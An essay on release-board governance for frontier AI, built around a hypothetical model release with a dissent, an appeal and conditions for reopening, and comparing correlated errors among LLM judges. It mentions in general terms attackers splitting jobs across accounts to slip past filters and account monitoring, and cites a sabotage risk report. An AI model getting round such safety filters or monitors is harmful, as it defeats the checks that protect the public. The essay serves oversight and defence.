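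| Evidence | Training continued for 12 days after the tests | Every test used a single conversation |
| Chance of a serious incident | 1 in 20, with little confidence | 1 in 10, but perhaps 1 in 50 or 1 in 4 |
| What would change my mind | At least 470 of the 500 requests blocked | Five outside testers fail for five days |
| First position, day 2 | Oppose | Oppose |
| New evidence, day 5 | 481 blocked | None |
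| Final position, day 5 | Release; the result meets the test I set | Oppose |
| Parts reviewed | Filters | Filters and account monitoring |
| Shares in Marlow | Yes | No |

The first seven fields follow the dissent record described earlier. A reader can check that Haddad changed her mind because of evidence she had asked for in advance. Marlow adds the last two fields because few people can judge every part of an AI system, and many employees own part of the company.

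Each objection should identify the step in the safety case that it disputes. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues examined a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks, with only seven components. To be 95 per cent confident in the conclusion, they needed about 99.3 per cent confidence in each component. At 95 per cent each, confidence in the conclusion would drop to about 70 per cent. The calculation assumes that the argument needs every component and that the components are independent. Even without independence, if the argument needs Marlow's monitoring to work, a reader who is only 60 per cent sure of the monitoring can't be more than 60 per cent sure of the argument, however good the other tests are.

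### The reply and the appeal

The chief executive answers on day 6:

> **Decision:** Release Finch to all customers on day 15. **Reply to Vega:** You are right that we have not tested split jobs. Last month our monitoring found 11 of the 12 groups of linked accounts that staff had set up, but the staff were not trying to hide. I put the risk at 1 in 50. **Other reasons:** A rival already sells a similar model, so waiting would prevent little harm. **What would change my mind:** One confirmed attack by this method.

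The written reply comes from the NRC's non-concurrence procedure, but at Marlow the decision-maker has to write it. A later reader can see that the chief executive rates the risk lower than Vega does and cites a rival's product to justify taking it.

Vega has until day 8 to appeal to the safety committee of Marlow's board. Unlike the NRC, Marlow lets contractors appeal, and for the following year nobody can end his contract without the committee's consent. The committee must answer by day 14. It can send the disputed claim to an outside reviewer it picks from a list that management and staff agreed on before the dispute.

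Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months on one round of review. Marlow's reviewer has only five days, so he or she cannot examine the whole safety case and tests only Vega's claim. Two of the reviewer's five testers get a split job past the filters. The monitoring catches one of them after six hours and misses the other.

On day 14 the committee partly overrules the chief executive. Business customers Marlow already knows can use Finch the next day, but everyone else must wait until the monitoring catches 19 of 20 staged attacks. NASA had no such halfway option with a shuttle launch, and neither does a company that lets people download its model, because the company can't recall the copies.

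If the committee misses its deadline, Marlow's rules allow only this limited release until the committee answers. The NRC normally leaves a disputed position in force during an appeal. That would work poorly here because attackers may need only a few days to exploit a weak filter.

### When the decision reopens

Marlow has approved version 4.2 with particular filters, and the approval lapses if those change. The board must look again if:

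- monitoring confirms an attack split across accounts;
- Marlow trains Finch further, gives it new tools or lets it run for longer;
- the filters block fewer than 470 of the 500 requests in a weekly repeat of the test;
- Marlow finds customers or staff whose conversations bypass the filters;
- 90 days pass.

A named employee checks the list every week, and any of the nine reviewers can ask for a new vote. Aircraft and reactors also change after approval, but an AI company can change its product for every customer in an afternoon. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend that a safety case explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it.

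The fourth condition has a precedent. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that a setting meant for internal use disabled the filters and the logging on the platforms where contractors rate Anthropic's models. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered roughly 50,000 people. Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 had not considered those platforms. The company later found no clearly concerning misuse, but it changed its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low", a correction that a board would have no occasion to make if it treated approval as final.

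### What Marlow publishes

On launch day Marlow publishes the 8–1 vote, a general description of Vega's objection, the chief executive's reply, the committee's decision and the conditions for reopening. It leaves out the reviewers' names. It also leaves out the details of the split jobs, because an objection to a filter may explain how to get past it, a risk that doesn't arise with an objection to a seal.

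Vega approves the public wording, and the outside reviewer confirms that the cuts don't hide the disagreement. Anthropic tried a version of this with a 2025 pilot report on the risk of its models acting against the company's intentions. It showed the redacted passages to an internal team and to METR, and asked both whether the redactions were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025). Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) announced the report together with both reviews in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*.

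Disagreement can also be published. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR released the original review alongside an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. Marlow could do the same with its own records, although an employee who disagrees with the company has more to lose than METR does.

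### Where older practices fit badly

AI companies release models far more often than NASA launched shuttles. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of one major release roughly every 110 days. Marlow's procedure takes 19 calendar days, about a sixth of that interval, which is too long to repeat for weekly updates. OpenAI's 2025 framework planned for frequent releases by combining quick, scalable tests with occasional deeper ones, and a release board could do the same. The board should compare each small update with the last version it fully reviewed, because 20 harmless-looking changes can add up to a different model.

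Companies choose the wording of many AI thresholds and can change it, whereas engineers can measure the temperature at which a seal stiffens. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous people. It now covers AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, and Anthropic says its models don't meet it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) expects companies to adjust a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and also to act cautiously when a risky model falls just short. Either response may be sensible, but a later reader needs to know which wording the reviewers applied. Marlow's file therefore contains a dated copy of the threshold, and any change to it before launch requires a new vote.

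Owning Marlow shares influences most of the board. Suppose a reviewer holds $2 million in Marlow stock and expects a delay to cut its price by 5 per cent. A vote against release would cost her $100,000 on paper. A disaster would cost her more, which gives shareholders some reason to be careful, but unlike the delay, it isn't certain. Excluding every shareholder would remove most of the people who understand Finch, so Marlow instead records who owns shares and reserves three of the nine seats for people who own none.

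The FDA can reject a drug that its advisers support, and the NRC can refuse a licence. An AI company usually needs no regulator's approval to release a model, so Vega's last appeal is to directors who also have a duty to the company. The example therefore relies heavily on an outside reviewer and on publication, though neither fully replaces an official who can block a release.

### AI models as reviewers

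Marlow also gives the evidence to three AI models from different developers, and all three recommend release. Their answers go in the file but do not count as votes, because language models tend to make the same mistakes.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct. He then measured how often the models erred on the same pairs. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

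effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

Nine models with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes (9 / 4.13). They would be equivalent to nine if they were uncorrelated and one if they were perfectly correlated. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise the total above 2.6.

All nine models agreed on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1 per cent of them. Kohli calculates that they would have been wrong on about 0.02 per cent if their errors had been independent. Their agreement was still informative, since the majority was wrong on 37 per cent of the other pairs. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Across three sets of questions, groups of ten human labels were worth four to six independent votes, though the comparison may favour people because people also defined the right answers.

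Choosing more accurate models may not make their errors more independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

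A majority vote of models can be less accurate than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 gave the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the right answer was often outvoted.

The evidence is mixed. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 judges for checking product data, each a different combination of model and instructions. The panel was worth only about 2.6 independent votes, but it outperformed each of its judges alone. Errors were more similar between models from the same family (a correlation of 0.53) than between models from different families (0.34), so Marlow gains some independence by using models from three developers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic models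 shared some confident errors, but its comparison had only 46 questions and was not statistically significant.

These studies used short questions with known answers. Nobody knows the correlation for release decisions, where the models would also share Marlow's evidence and any mistake in it. Barrett, Fox and colleagues propose using language models as the experts in a Delphi panel, a method for combining expert estimates, partly because others can reproduce the result. This is an advantage, but repeating the procedure can also reproduce any error the models share.

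AI reviewers are more useful for finding problems than for voting, because a correct criticism is valuable even if other models miss it. Anthropic gave a version of Claude access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it what a draft of the company's August 2026 risk report had left out or misrepresented. The review took 24 minutes, according to The Next Web. Claude wrote that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports" and disclosed that senior staff had disagreed about raising the risk level, and Anthropic published both remarks.

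Anthropic's staff could have disclosed the disagreement themselves, and a company shouldn't rely on its own model to do it. Kim and colleagues found that models grading other models overrated less accurate ones, especially those from the grader's own developer. *JuryProbe* (2026) proposes checking a panel's riskiest "accept" verdicts against evidence. For Marlow, that means a person checks the test logs whenever the three models agree that a critical safeguard works.

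### Objections to the procedure

Marlow's sales staff will complain about delay, and they have a point if a rival launches in the same week. The longest part of the procedure applies only when someone appeals, so without an appeal Finch could launch after day 8. Marlow could save more time by starting the procedure before training ends, but then the reviewers would be judging an earlier version, which was Haddad's objection. Changes that only tighten the filters should go out at once and be reviewed afterwards.

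Some dissent will be trivial or strategic. A reviewer might oppose Finch because her own project would get its computing power. The form makes this harder by requiring a testable claim, and the committee can reject a weak appeal in a day if it gives written reasons. Checking reviewers' forecasts against events is of limited help. If a reviewer correctly gives each of 20 releases a 1 in 10 chance of an incident, there is still a 12 per cent chance that none of them has one.

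Marlow's lawyers will worry that a plaintiff could quote its dissent records. But politicians also ask whether companies were warned. After three security incidents involving Anthropic's models, US Rep. Casar's office (2026) complained in a letter that the company had not fully answered whether anyone had warned it beforehand. A company with dissent records can answer that question, though the answer may still help a plaintiff win a lawsuit, however the dissent form is designed.

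Leaks are a more serious worry, since Vega's notes could teach attackers his method. Marlow keeps the method in a separate file that only the testers, the committee and the outside reviewer can open. Gomez and colleagues discuss similar controls for auditors, including tiered access and time limits. An internal auditor could hold the file. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) proposes an auditor who reports to the board and could also be a contact for whistleblowers. Keeping dissent records would fit that job, though the article warns that senior management can capture an internal auditor.

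The procedure could also become a formality, with all nine forms reading "no new concerns" by the tenth release. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) acknowledges the similar criticism that safety cases can give a false sense of assurance. Gomez and colleagues propose that internal auditors examine release gates, escalation and the power to override controls. Such audits could show whether anyone still uses these mechanisms.

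Marlow could go further and test whether reviewers are still reading the evidence by occasionally planting a known error in it, after telling them that it does this. If all nine miss a test result for the wrong model version, their next unanimous approval deserves less trust. The chair would have to reveal the error before the final vote. The idea is untested on release boards, and some reviewers would resent it.

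### What to ask for when everyone approved

An outside auditor who sees a 9–0 vote should ask for:

- the exact question, including the model version, the filters and who would get access;
- every reviewer's first written answer, with the time, and the names of anyone who did not give one;
- a list of who chose the reviewers, whom they replaced or left out, and who owns shares;
- the evidence each reviewer read, and whether anyone worked from the raw results;
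- the reason for every change of position;
- the wording of the safety threshold on that day and any recent changes to it;
- the names of any AI reviewers, their instructions and their full answers;
- the last release that somebody opposed, the reply, and what happened to that person's job;
- the conditions for reopening the decision, and proof that someone checks them.
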